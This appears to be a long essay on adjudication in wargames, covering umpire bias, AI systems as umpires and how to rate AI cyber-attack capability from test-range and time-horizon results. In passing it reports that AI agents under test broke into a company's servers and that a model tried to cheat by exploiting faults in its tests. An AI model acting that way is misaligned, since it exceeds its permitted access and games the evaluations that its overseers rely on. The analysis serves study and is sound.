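Suppose an umpire rules on the first move that Blue's malware has shut down one of Red's ports and spread to a second, because all of Red's ports share a network. On the third move, Blue uses similar malware against a third port, and the umpire rules that it fails because each port has its own network. Either ruling would be reasonable alone, but they contradict each other. Blue's commander planned the later attack based on the first ruling, and may now decide that the malware is unreliable. *Wargame Pathologies* recommends writing down the major assumptions behind each ruling. Here, a note that Red's ports share a network would have been enough to prevent the contradiction.

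### Millennium Challenge 2002

Umpires may also reverse a result deliberately. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large exercise run by US Joint Forces Command that combined simulated forces with real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded Red. In the widely told version, much of which comes from Van Riper himself, Red struck first with missiles and small boats and sank sixteen of Blue's warships, including an aircraft carrier. The staff then put the ships back into the game and restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper stepped down in protest.

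Restoring the ships may have been justified. The command had real troops waiting to take part, and they would have learned nothing if the game had ended with the fleet sunk. Restoring the ships amounts to fixing an effect partway through the game. The staff could have recorded the loss as one result and announced that play would continue as if the attack had failed. A Blue victory after that could not show that Blue's fleet would survive such an attack. Restricting Red is harder to defend, because it removes the opposition Blue was supposed to face in the later moves.

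The sinking of the ships was also a ruling, since a person or a program determined how many missiles got through. People who retell the story often treat the sinking as what would really have happened. Critics who distrust the staff's second decision should also ask what the first one was based on.

An article in War on the Rocks sets out six rules of wargame design and says the command broke all of them. The first is never to mix a discussion game, an experiment and a real exercise, because nobody can then analyse any of them properly. The mixture also put pressure on the umpires, since real units have timetables and simulated ones don't.

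A working group that Downes-Martin chaired in 2017 looked at deliberately misleading wargames. According to *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, studies of scientific fraud nearly always find three risk factors: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly. The group thought all three were clearly present in wargaming, but accepted that this doesn't prove any particular game dishonest.

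The group advises against letting sponsors, or anyone else with a major stake in the result, umpire or play Blue. They can play Red, where they have a reason to look for weaknesses in their own plan. The group also wants umpires to work from written rules that the sponsor has approved. This gives the sponsor some influence over the results, but that influence comes before play and in a form a reviewer can read.

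### The same 378 actions under different umpires

These accounts show that an umpire can change a result, but they don't show how often this happens. Epstein tried to measure that in an October 2026 preprint by having AI systems rule again on 378 actions from nine games, using the original die rolls.

The games came from the Long Game Project, a consultancy he founded. They covered an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and what investigators could prove afterwards. Seven roles, including the laboratory, the investigators and a regulator, followed a fixed script for six one-month turns. No player could react to a ruling, so any change in an action's result had to come from the umpire.

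For each action, the player stated its odds of success, with reasons for and against. Epstein compared four ways of ruling:

- Under the rulebook, the stated odds set the minimum roll on a twenty-sided die. The number of reasons for the action, minus the number against, changes the roll by up to three. The player's resources can change it too.
- An AI umpire starts from the rulebook's figures and may adjust them within limits, giving a reason.
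- An AI umpire sets the figures itself and treats the player's odds as just another claim.
- Four AI umpires each rule alone, and the median of their odds decides.

In one case, a player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die came up 10. The rulebook required at least 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. An AI umpire ruling alone required at least 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

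Epstein then gave the same umpires the same actions a second time. The table shows how many results changed between one run and another:

| AI umpire | Adjusting the rulebook | Ruling alone |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 6.1% | 13.5% |

For Opus, that is about 11 of the 378 results with the rulebook and about 60 without it. Epstein points out that the direction was predictable, since an umpire who starts from a given number should vary less. But Opus changed the rulebook's minimum roll in about five rulings out of six, so its consistency did not come from copying the rulebook. Gemini kept the minimum roll 93 per cent of the time, yet was less consistent than Opus.

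Replacing one AI with the other changed 17.5 per cent of results when they ruled alone. Most of that was the inconsistency each AI showed when it ruled twice. The swap added about 3 percentage points, with or without the rulebook, and nine games are too few to be sure of that. So two umpires who disagree about an order may not hold different views, because one of them might have ruled differently on another day.

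The panel changed 40 of the rulebook's results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. A sponsor who checked for bias by comparing the totals would have found almost none. But in a war it matters a lot whether the attack that fails is on the radars or on a fuel depot. Epstein did not run the panel twice, so some of the 40 changes may reflect inconsistency in the panel's judgments.

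### How many rulings a finding rests on

The original exercise had published four findings. Epstein worked out which rulings each one depended on, then checked in how many of the nine games it still appeared under the AI umpires:

| Published finding | Rulings behind it | Games, under the rulebook | Games, under AI umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actors adopt a condition on releasing future agents | 190 | 9 | 8 to 9 |
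| The laboratory lets outside investigators in | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 |
| The next AI agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| The investigators admit a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 |

The finding that the next generation of agents resumed the work in two-thirds of the games rested on one kind of action, which came up in 15 rulings across the nine games. That share rose in one of the reruns Epstein reports and fell in the other three. Someone who read only the published result would not have known that running the same umpire again could change it.

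Epstein advises counting the rulings behind a conclusion before arguing about how good the umpire is. The count is useful, but only as a rough guide. The finding with 11 rulings behind it was steadier than the one with 15, perhaps because most of those 11 were not close calls. Epstein offers the idea as a hypothesis, since four findings are too few to establish a rule.

A finding can depend on far fewer rulings than these. In the earlier example, Blue's victory by cyber attack and missile salvo depended on two rulings.

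### What the experiment can't show

The study measures only how consistent the rulings are. Nobody knows which of the 378 rulings were right, and Epstein does not compare any of them with a human umpire's rulings. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI systems' rulings.

An umpire who follows a bad rulebook will be consistently wrong. Epstein's rulebook adds five percentage points for each extra reason a player lists, up to a limit, much like the dice rule that Tom Mouat stopped using in serious policy games. The players' stated odds averaged 58.5 per cent, while the rulebook's averaged 74.3 per cent. An umpire tied to the rulebook would be that generous every time. Downes-Martin, quoted by Epstein, also warns that methods which assume people already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". Some of the variation between umpires may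 be worth keeping when a game involves a weapon that nobody understands.

The evidence has other limits. No other researchers have reviewed the preprint, all nine games share one scenario, and Epstein's consultancy could profit from interest in the subject. The reruns came six weeks after the first runs, so the companies may have changed their systems in between. The AI umpires also had less information about the game than a human umpire would.

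Human umpires may be more or less consistent than this. Dstl complains that umpires in matrix games judge similar actions very differently, which suggests that they have the same problem, but it gives no percentage. People are also harder to test, because an umpire who sees the same order again will remember her first ruling. The nearest equivalent to repeating an order is to have a second group of umpires rule on the same orders in another room, and to compare the two sets of rulings after the game.

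### AI systems as umpires

Some critics want the US Navy to computerise adjudication to make its wargames more rigorous. Wargamers at the Naval War College, writing in War on the Rocks, see benefits in new technology but deny that more of it necessarily means more rigour. Epstein's results support them on AI umpires. An AI umpire with no rulebook gave a different result about one time in seven, whereas a campaign model like STORM applies the same rules to the same orders every time, apart from its random numbers.

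An AI umpire does have one advantage in that the staff can ask it to rule on the same move again. If it gives Blue's attack a 40 per cent chance of success on one run and 65 per cent on the next, they know the ruling is unstable before anyone rolls a die. They can then turn to a human expert or play both results.

Asking the AI how confident it is would be much less informative. In Epstein's panel, an answer counted as "not sure" if the umpire's stated confidence fell below 0.4. None of the 1,511 rulings met that threshold, and the lowest stated confidence was 0.56.

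### Logs, rotation and challenges

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) covers games about changing what people think and do, where umpires have as little data as they do for cyber attacks. It warns that flawed adjudication can lead to "false lessons and strategic miscalculation", and recommends several safeguards.

Umpires should record the reasons for their rulings, and analysts should collect data from umpires as rigorously as from players. A log prevents contradictions like the one about Red's ports if someone reads it before the next ruling. It is less effective against bias, because an umpire who wants a certain result can usually think of a respectable reason for it. Writing down the reason and the odds before rolling the die at least stops her from adjusting them to fit the roll.

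Logging also takes time that umpires in a game as large as Global 14B don't have. The ministry accepts that many actions need no detailed ruling, and suggests giving more attention to outcomes that could change the course of the game. The designers can list some of these in advance by asking which rulings would change the answer to the sponsor's question.

**Rotation** means changing the umpires between games. The ministry suggests short, repeated games in which people swap between playing Red or Blue and umpiring. Suppose one umpire gives Blue's plan A a 70 per cent chance of success and plan B 50, while a stricter umpire gives them 40 and 20. If the generous umpire rules on plan A and the strict one on plan B, A looks better by 50 points. If both umpires rule on both plans, the averages are 55 and 35, a difference of 20 points, which matches each umpire's own view of the gap.

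Rotating the umpires takes four games instead of two, and it corrects only for umpires who are generous or strict about every action. Epstein's AI umpires differed mainly over which actions should succeed, and four games would not average that out. Rotation also doesn't help if all the umpires have learned the same mistaken idea about radars.

The ministry favours a form of semi-rigid adjudication because it lets people challenge rulings. The rules produce a provisional result, the players discuss it, and the umpires then settle the outcome. In one game, the staff drew a diagram of how each action affected things like local poverty and criminality, so that players and experts could see the reasoning and suggest changes. The discussion may expose a bad assumption, but the provisional result will probably influence what people conclude. If the rules give a provisional result of three hours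 for how long the radars stay offline, and everyone then settles on two, their agreement is weak evidence for two. The staff could ask a few experts for their own estimates before showing them the provisional result.

When secrecy prevents players from seeing the reasoning, other people have to challenge it. The ministry wants a "red team" to do this, meaning a group that questions assumptions, not the players who represent the enemy. The red team should examine both the method of adjudication and its results. But the ministry makes the game controller the final judge of rulings and tells the controller to ensure that they support the game's objectives. A controller with a timetable to keep may feel the same pressure as the staff of Millennium Challenge. The independent review board that the 2017 working group proposed would be better placed to object, because its members aren't responsible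 for finishing the game on time.

The ministry also recommends **confidence statements**, which describe in words how much trust a ruling deserves. These are more useful to a sponsor if they name what the ruling depends on instead of just saying "low confidence". An example is "Blue's attack works only if Red's service company still has remote access". Someone can then look for evidence on that assumption, and if it is wrong, the staff know which ruling to change and which later moves to replay.

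## Which solutions carry over to advanced AI

In the earlier examples, Blue attacked Red's air-defence network with malware that its hackers had prepared. Blue's commander could instead order an AI system to break into the network by itself, and the umpire would again have to decide whether the attack works. Outside testers publish some results for AI systems, which gives the umpire a starting point that is rarely available for secret cyber weapons. But those results come from test networks, while Red's network has people guarding it.

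The purpose of the game still determines how exact the ruling must be, and Phil Dupree's scheme for Marine Corps games carries over with little change. If officers want to discover what an AI attacker might be useful for, the umpire can let it into the network and watch what the officers do next. If the sponsor wants to know whether the AI should replace a team of human hackers, the umpires need odds accurate enough to distinguish the AI from the team. Otherwise the umpires' assumption decides the result, as it did in RAND's 2020 experiment with robots that never failed.

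Blue also has to name the system and say what result Blue wants. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* (2026), an essay by a game designer, describes a game in Berkeley whose players disagreed about whether the team called "The AI" represented a superintelligence acting for itself or people misusing a powerful model. Nobody could give sensible odds for that team's actions before settling which it was.

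### Ten attempts on a test range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the network as having about 20 computers in four sections. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours.

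AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this model, made by the American company Anthropic, finished 3 of its 10 attempts. No model had finished before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model scored 6 out of 10.

An umpire could turn these scores directly into odds. On a twenty-sided die, the earlier version would need 15 or more and the newer one 9 or more. But ten attempts are very few, and a confidence interval shows how much room they leave for luck:

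| Version of Mythos Preview | Attempts finished | Odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, reported in April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer, reported in May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |

The first interval, from 7 to 65 per cent, covers the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the test. If the true rate were 7 per cent, three or more successes in ten would happen only about one time in forty, and if it were 65 per cent, three or fewer would be equally rare.

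The intervals overlap from 26 to 65 per cent, but overlap alone doesn't prove that the versions are equally good, so we should compare them directly. Together they succeeded in nine of twenty attempts. If they were equally good, the newer version would have had six or more of those nine successes about 18 per cent of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the newer version is better. AISI also found that the newer version finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one could not complete. The newer version is probably stronger, but an umpire shouldn't conclude that it is twice as strong.

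The difference could easily change a player's decision. Blue's bold plan for its bombers was worth choosing only if the attack on the radars had more than a 57 per cent chance of working, so the safer plan is better at 30 per cent and the bold one at 60. But 57 per cent lies inside both intervals, so ten attempts would be too few to settle the choice even if Red's network were exactly like the range.

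More attempts would narrow the interval, and they cost far less than missile firings. AISI puts the cost of a long run at about $85 for two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At that price, a hundred runs would cost $8,500, and if 60 of them succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 50 and 70 per cent.

The scores also leave out how far the failed attempts got. The earlier version completed an average of 22 steps over its ten attempts. Since three attempts completed all 32, the other seven must have averaged about 18. A player who wants to read one department's files may not need to control the whole network, so the table should have rows for partial control as well as complete success.

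Estimating the odds of the whole attack from the odds of each step instead would be risky. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each would give 30 per cent for the whole attack, and 98.4 per cent would give 60. Few experts could tell a 96.3 per cent chance from a 98.4 per cent one, so a measured result for the whole chain is more useful than 32 careful guesses.

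### From the range to a defended network

Extra runs make the odds more precise only for the range. AISI lists several ways in which its ranges are easier than real networks, and each gives the umpire something else to estimate:

| On the range | On a defended network |
|---|---|
| The attacker starts with access | Blue has to get in first |
| Nobody is defending, and there are no defensive tools | People and software look for intruders and shut them out |
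| Setting off an alarm costs nothing | An alarm may end the attack and reveal how Blue got in |
| Experts have arranged the weaknesses into a complete route | There may be no complete route |
| There are about 20 computers | There may be thousands, some of them specialised military equipment |

AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests that include active defenders.

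Until such tests exist, the umpire can treat the range result as one row in a longer table, like the trial result in the table for the robot vehicle. Suppose Blue has a 0.5 chance of getting in and, once inside, a 0.5 chance of avoiding Red's defenders (both figures are invented). The attack then succeeds 7.5 per cent of the time with the earlier version and 15 per cent with the newer one. If both guesses rise to 0.8, the earlier version succeeds 19 per cent of the time, more than the newer version did with the lower guesses. The two guesses therefore affect the result more than the measured difference between the versions.

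Other tests give some help with the missing rows. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers a more recent OpenAI model. Astra averaged a 100 per cent success rate in simulated network attacks but 52 per cent in evasion tests, and it did not succeed against fully hardened targets. An umpire who looked only at the first score would greatly overrate Astra. The evasion score can't go straight into the table, because the table needs the chance that Blue, once inside, will avoid Red's particular defenders.

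The umpire also has to decide what counts as one attempt. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and doesn't affect the others, ten attempts have a 97 per cent chance of at least one success, and a player with a large budget will order ten. On a defended network, the first failure may alert Red, so later attempts should have worse odds. The odds could also improve. RAND saw one AI model save time and money by using the progress another model had already made on the same target. If Red finds the first intruder but doesn't clean up properly, the second may be able to start from the progress the first one made.

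A table is a fair basis for a ruling if the tests used the same version of the system on a task close to the one the player has ordered, and if someone can estimate the missing steps separately. Each row also needs a date. By July, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were almost completing The Last Ones, so a table written in May would already have underestimated the best available attacker.

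### When people have to supply the odds

Pooled odds work for the missing rows much as they do for other weapons. People who run networks can estimate how soon Red would notice an intruder, and people who test AI models can estimate what the system would do after an alarm, so neither group has to guess about the other's subject. The method requires that the people giving odds know something relevant and all answer the same question.

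People estimating an AI system's abilities may not have the same version in mind. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains why people disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An early internal version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version given to Project Glasswing participants was much stronger, and both had the same name. The median of those people's estimates would have described a system between the two that nobody was using. The facilitator should therefore include the version and test date in the question.

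The player who owns the AI should not set its odds. Under the rulebook in the exercise that Epstein studied, a player who believes in the system can make it more powerful just by claiming higher odds. When a panel of four AI umpires set the roll from their own estimates, their figures barely correlated with the players' claims (+0.09). Copying the players would have given −1, because higher odds mean a lower roll. Independent estimates can remove the player's influence, although Epstein had no way to check whether they were more accurate.

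**Fixing the effect** avoids the need to estimate odds, and it works for AI when the game is about how people respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet facing a wave of cyberattacks. Criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer the government had funded and publicly supported. In the second turn, a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards was released for anyone to download.

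Since the scenario stated that the criminals' attacks were working, no umpire had to decide how capable FlowGPT was. The officials could spend their time discussing whether to act against a company they had funded and whether to share intelligence with countries outside a small group of allies. Without agreed thresholds, they spent much of it debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem. That debate is useful evidence for governments, but it partly depended on what the designers wrote. It might have been shorter if the scenario had opened with hospitals closing across the country.

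The change in the second turn matters because a government can put pressure on a company but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. But the same officials had just played the first turn, so practice may explain some of the difference in their behaviour. To measure the effect of downloadable models, designers could give one version to half of the groups and the other to the rest, as Lin-Greenberg did with his drone and crewed aircraft.

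### Systems that only the laboratory has seen

Players may also claim to use an AI system that its developer has not released. As with the secret jammer, a separate cleared cell could rule on the claim. The cell would see the developer's test results and tell the other umpires only the outcome.

Staffing the cell is difficult. A government clearance gives an umpire no right to see a private company's results, so the staff would need the company's agreement before the game. The company's own employees know the system best, but they have a stake in whether it looks powerful or safe. The officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises also had to rely on what FlowGPT's developer chose to share, because they had no trustworthy way to assess the system independently.

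Outside testers with access to an unreleased model would be better placed to rule on it because they wouldn't have to take the developer's word for what it can do. AISI, for example, received access to the newer version of Mythos Preview and tested it. A cleared cell therefore helps if it has independent test results. If nobody has tested the capability, the cell can still protect secret information, but its rulings will be guesses no better than anyone else's.

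Leaks may matter more in games about AI companies than in military ones, because the person playing a rival laboratory may work for one. The essay on the Berkeley game mentions that its designer was about to present it to AI executives. Such people would learn a good deal about an unreleased model if its attacks succeeded three times in a row, particularly if they knew the cell was using real results.

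**One hidden roll** before the game is useful when the umpire doesn't know whether a capability exists. Whether any available AI system can break into a fully hardened network is that kind of question, much like the one about the untested jammer. Mythos Preview can finish the range The Last Ones but sometimes doesn't, so the umpire should roll for each attempt instead.

Designers then have to decide which actions share the hidden roll. Copies of the same model should, because they would have the same weaknesses. It is harder to know whether two different tasks should. AISI points out that when a model stalls partway through a range, it isn't clear from the record whether the model lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep a long plan going. A planning problem might also make the model fail when Blue asks it to manage a month of supply convoys, while a lack of hacking skill might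 not affect the convoys. The designers may have to choose one explanation, write it down and try the other in a second game.

The method also assumes that the answer stays the same until the game ends, which is reasonable for a game that covers a week of fighting.

### How games about AI make these rulings

The longest-running example is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and as AI developers racing one another. The project is based at CSER, a University of Cambridge centre, whose page *Intelligence Rising* says that researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed the game to let decision-makers test their assumptions. It has had five versions for different audiences, including an online role-play game and an educational board game.

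Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw lessons from facilitators who oversaw 43 games in four years. Races to build AI tended to make the situation unstable. Players often reached international agreements, but these proved hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of AI development.

Most wargames are played far fewer than 43 times. These games are good evidence of what players try and argue about, but weaker evidence of what an AI system would achieve, because the facilitators who reported the patterns also helped produce them. For example, if facilitators usually let players steal a rival's AI model, cybersecurity would look vital in game after game. A record of how many thefts players attempted, with the odds and results, would make it possible to check for this effect. The Halsey games have the same weakness.

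More recent exercises differ widely in how they rule. The Berkeley game, The Endgame, had about 40 players and three rounds. Contrary Research has published rules for a game of negotiation and strategy in a world based on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Faculty's *AI Wargame Studio* offers two-hour workshops in which executives face a sudden threat to their business. The table compares them with two exercises that use more familiar methods:

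| Exercise | What decides whether an action works | Closest military method |
|---|---|---|
| The Endgame | The game master's discretion | Free adjudication |
| Contrary Research's game | An AI game master, which receives all the private orders together and uses no dice | Free, closed adjudication |
| Faculty's workshops | An AI adjudicator, which works from a locked list of actions | A menu of actions |
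| Shamir and colleagues' exercises | The scenario, for the criminals' attacks | A fixed effect |
| The exercise Epstein studied | The player's stated odds, the reasons for and against, and a die | A matrix game with rigid rules |

The Endgame describes a game with neither odds nor limits. China's players could launch cyberattacks on the United States simply by declaring them, and nobody knew in advance how much the game master would allow in one turn. The essay proposes limiting players by their money, talent, infrastructure, chip production and computing power. That would restrict how many AI attacks a team can order, but the umpire would still need odds for each one.

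Time pressure makes this worse. One reader who commented on the essay had played both The Endgame, which took an hour and a half, and a wargame by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which took more than six hours. The reader learned about as much from each, and both times wanted accurate responses to creative strategies instead of the game master's quick rulings. This is one person's opinion, but naval umpires with ten seconds per order faced a similar problem.

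The AI Futures Project specifies the starting situation of its game. The version described in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that writes code as well as the company's best engineers. Players therefore don't have to argue about whether such a system is possible, but they still need rulings on what it does for them afterwards.

A game without dice still involves chance if an AI is the umpire, because the AI may rule differently on the same action a second time, as Epstein found. Contrary Research tells its players that its game has "no luck", because outcomes depend on their strategy and negotiation. But a team in a diceless game could lose because of the ruling the AI happened to give, with no die roll to show that chance was involved. The staff could reduce the problem by asking the AI for several rulings on each important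 action and rolling a die when the rulings differ.

Faculty's locked list leaves the AI adjudicator less to invent, and its reports to each team resemble those that naval umpires write. As usual with menus, though, an executive can't try an idea that isn't on the list.

The exercise Epstein studied is closest to military practice because it has a written rule and a visible roll, and the software saves the reasons and inputs for every ruling. However, it lacks an independent source for the odds. Epstein also suggests having a computer check whatever has a definite answer, such as whether a player has the resources for an action, and letting the umpire rule on the rest. A game about AI could easily treat money and computing power this way.

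**Logged reasons** carry over to all of these games if the log identifies the AI system precisely. Epstein wants anyone who publishes AI-judged results to include a statement of the judge's exact version and settings, how often it changes its rulings, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. In his own statement, he admits that he did not record the exact versions or settings, so it may be impossible to repeat his experiment exactly.

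The log should include the same detail when a player uses an AI system. A good entry would name the newer version of Mythos Preview, give its result of 6 out of 10 on a range without defenders, and add that the umpire halved the odds because Red's staff were watching the network. "Mythos Preview, 60 per cent" would leave out the version, the test conditions and the umpire's adjustment. If AISI later tests the same version against active defenders, the game staff can replace the umpire's guess with the new result and check whether Blue's attack would still have worked.

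## Where AI's generality and speed defeat these methods

An umpire can rule on an AI system that breaks into one network much as she would rule on new malware. But a commander with a general AI system will want to use it for other work too, such as routing supply convoys, choosing targets, translating intercepted messages and drafting offers to neutral countries. If the umpire overrates that system, she may get almost every ruling in the game wrong, whereas overrating a jammer would distort only her rulings on jamming.

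### One mistake behind ten rulings

Suppose Blue orders ten actions and wins the campaign if at least seven succeed. The umpire believes that Blue's AI raises each action's chance of success from 50 to 70 per cent. (These figures are invented.) If she is right, Blue has a 65 per cent chance of winning, compared with 17 per cent if the AI doesn't help at all.

Now suppose Blue uses ten unrelated weapons instead, and the umpire rates each at 70 per cent. She is again wrong by 20 points every time, but she overrates five weapons and underrates the other five:

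| What the umpire rated at 70% | True odds | Blue's chance of seven or more successes |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, rated correctly | 70% for all ten | 65% |
| Ten separate weapons | 90% for five, 50% for five | 66% |
| One AI system, overrated | 50% for all ten | 17% |
| One AI system, underrated | 90% for all ten | 99% |

Mistakes about separate weapons tend to cancel out, while mistakes about a single AI system go the same way every time. If a game had ten weapons, and the estimate for each were independently and equally likely to be too high or too low, all ten would be wrong in the same direction in only one game out of 512.

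Playing the game again at 70 per cent would not reveal the problem. The staff could use a hidden roll before each game to set the AI's rating at 50, 70 or 90 per cent, with equal chances, and keep it for all ten actions. Blue would nearly always win at one of these ratings and usually lose at another. The sponsor would at least see that the result depended more on the rating than on Blue's plan.

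A single rating is also too simple, because AI systems are much better at some jobs than others. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's own figures for its coding agents. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of jobs monitoring the training of a model and 72 per cent of those answering technical questions, but in only 29 per cent of jobs building environments for training and testing models and 25 per cent of those writing code to run finished models. An umpire who used the average of these four figures, 51 per cent, would be wrong by more than 20 points for every type of job.

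The umpire could rate the system separately for each kind of work, but most of the available measurements cover software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, looked at other fields, including self-driving, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar growth but very different levels of ability, though the data were often less robust than for software. Nobody has a comparable score for winning over a neutral government. The same mistake can also affect several ratings, for example if the umpire overrates the system's ability to keep a long plan going.

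The game Intelligence Rising reduces AI progress to two "lanes", one for understanding language and the world and one for learning to act in complicated environments. Teams move up the levels of each lane by investing in research, but the facilitator still has to decide what a level lets a team do. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) admit that ruling in real time can be hard because the subject is so broad and players can try anything. Facilitators varied slightly in how they ruled on some questions, including how safe an advanced AI system was, and one such ruling can decide how the game ends.

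### Plans the umpire could not have made

In 2019 the US Army War College brought together two dozen officers and civilian experts to work out how to put AI into a wargame. Breaking Defense's *Simulating A Super Brain* describes the discussion. A designer can represent a new aircraft by giving it a range and a chance of hitting its target, as the Naval War College did with carriers between the world wars. The group could find no such figure for one side becoming more intelligent, so it looked for ways to help the players on that side:

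| Advantage for the side with AI | What it represents |
|---|---|
| More time for each move | Faster thinking |
| More players, or suggestions from the public online | A wider choice of plans |
| A current map, while the other side sees last turn's | Faster analysis of intelligence |
| Orders that take effect at once, while the other side's wait a turn | Automated staff work |
| All its commanders in one room, while the other side's sit apart | Fast, secure communications |

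These methods are inexpensive and need no new technology. They suit AI that processes information quickly, because an umpire can enforce a one-turn delay without knowing how the software works. But the designers choose the size of the AI's advantage. If Red's orders arrive two turns late, Red will probably lose, and the game will not show whether real AI would delay Red by two turns or two hours.

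The group also wanted to persuade senior officers to pay for AI. "Once they see it, the money will follow," one participant said. A game with that purpose can help a general picture what AI might do, but it is poor evidence that the Army should buy it. (The journalist who wrote the article took part in the discussion, and some of the ideas were partly his.)

None of these advantages gives a team a plan that people could not have thought of. Suppose Blue's AI recommends sending the bombers in an order that looks absurd to every officer. An umpire who relies on her judgement will rule that the raid fails. Five experts might each give it a 10 per cent chance, and their close agreement would make the ruling look sound. In a matrix game, Blue's player has to give reasons why the plan would work, and he may be unable to because he doesn't understand it. But if the umpire trusts the plan because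 an AI made it, Blue can win any argument by claiming that its AI has found a way to make an action work.

Umpires can sometimes check a plan they could not have made. A computer can confirm that a convoy schedule gets fuel to every unit on time, even if no officer would have found it. If the plan is to deceive Red, the staff can have a real AI write the false messages and see whether Red's player believes them. Participants in the Army discussion suggested letting existing AI systems play and replacing them as better ones appeared. Specialists would still need to check whether a winning plan would work in a war, as they did after the STORM tournament.

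In most fields this is probably not yet the umpire's main problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to iXBT, OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though one researcher doubted that this would last. These findings concern AI research and philosophy, not war, but they suggest that an umpire can usually treat an AI planner as a fast and well-informed staff in a game set in 2026, with less reason to do so in one set in 2030.

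### Ratings that go out of date during the game

AI systems also improve over the period a game simulates. The most widely used measure of this improvement is the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR researchers proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon at 50 per cent success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

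Suppose a game has six turns of six months each, and Blue's AI starts with a time horizon of one hour. Six turns cover 36 months, so a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 2^(36/7), or about 35 times. One that doubles every four months grows by 2^(36/4), or 512 times. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast:

| After turn | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
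|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 2 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours |
| 3 | 5.9 hours | 23 hours |
| 4 | 11 hours | 64 hours |
| 5 | 20 hours | 181 hours |
| 6 | 35 hours | 512 hours |

The two systems are fairly similar after the first turn, but by the end one can do about a week of a person's work and the other about three months' worth. At either rate of improvement, an adjudication table that was right on the first turn would be badly out of date by the third.

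It is hard to say which rate a designer should use. In its January update, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At 89 days, the horizon would grow about 5,000-fold over the six turns.

The estimates behind these rates are uncertain too. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes with no change to the model, mostly because METR changed its set of tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

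METR has warned since May 2026 on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. In the illustration, the faster system passes 16 hours during the third turn, so an umpire would have no reliable measurements for the second half of the game. METR (2026) also found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting faults in the tests.

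METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they add in the full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Even if the umpire knew an AI system's exact time horizon, she could not set the odds of success from it alone. METR's original tasks are self-contained and mostly involve software, but METR (2026) points out that most months-long human work requires collaboration. A system with a 512-hour horizon might not be able to replace a staff officer for three months.

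The 50 per cent figure can also mislead. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As with the untested jammer, a separate roll for each attempt would hide the fact that the model always fails at some tasks.

### Too many events in one turn

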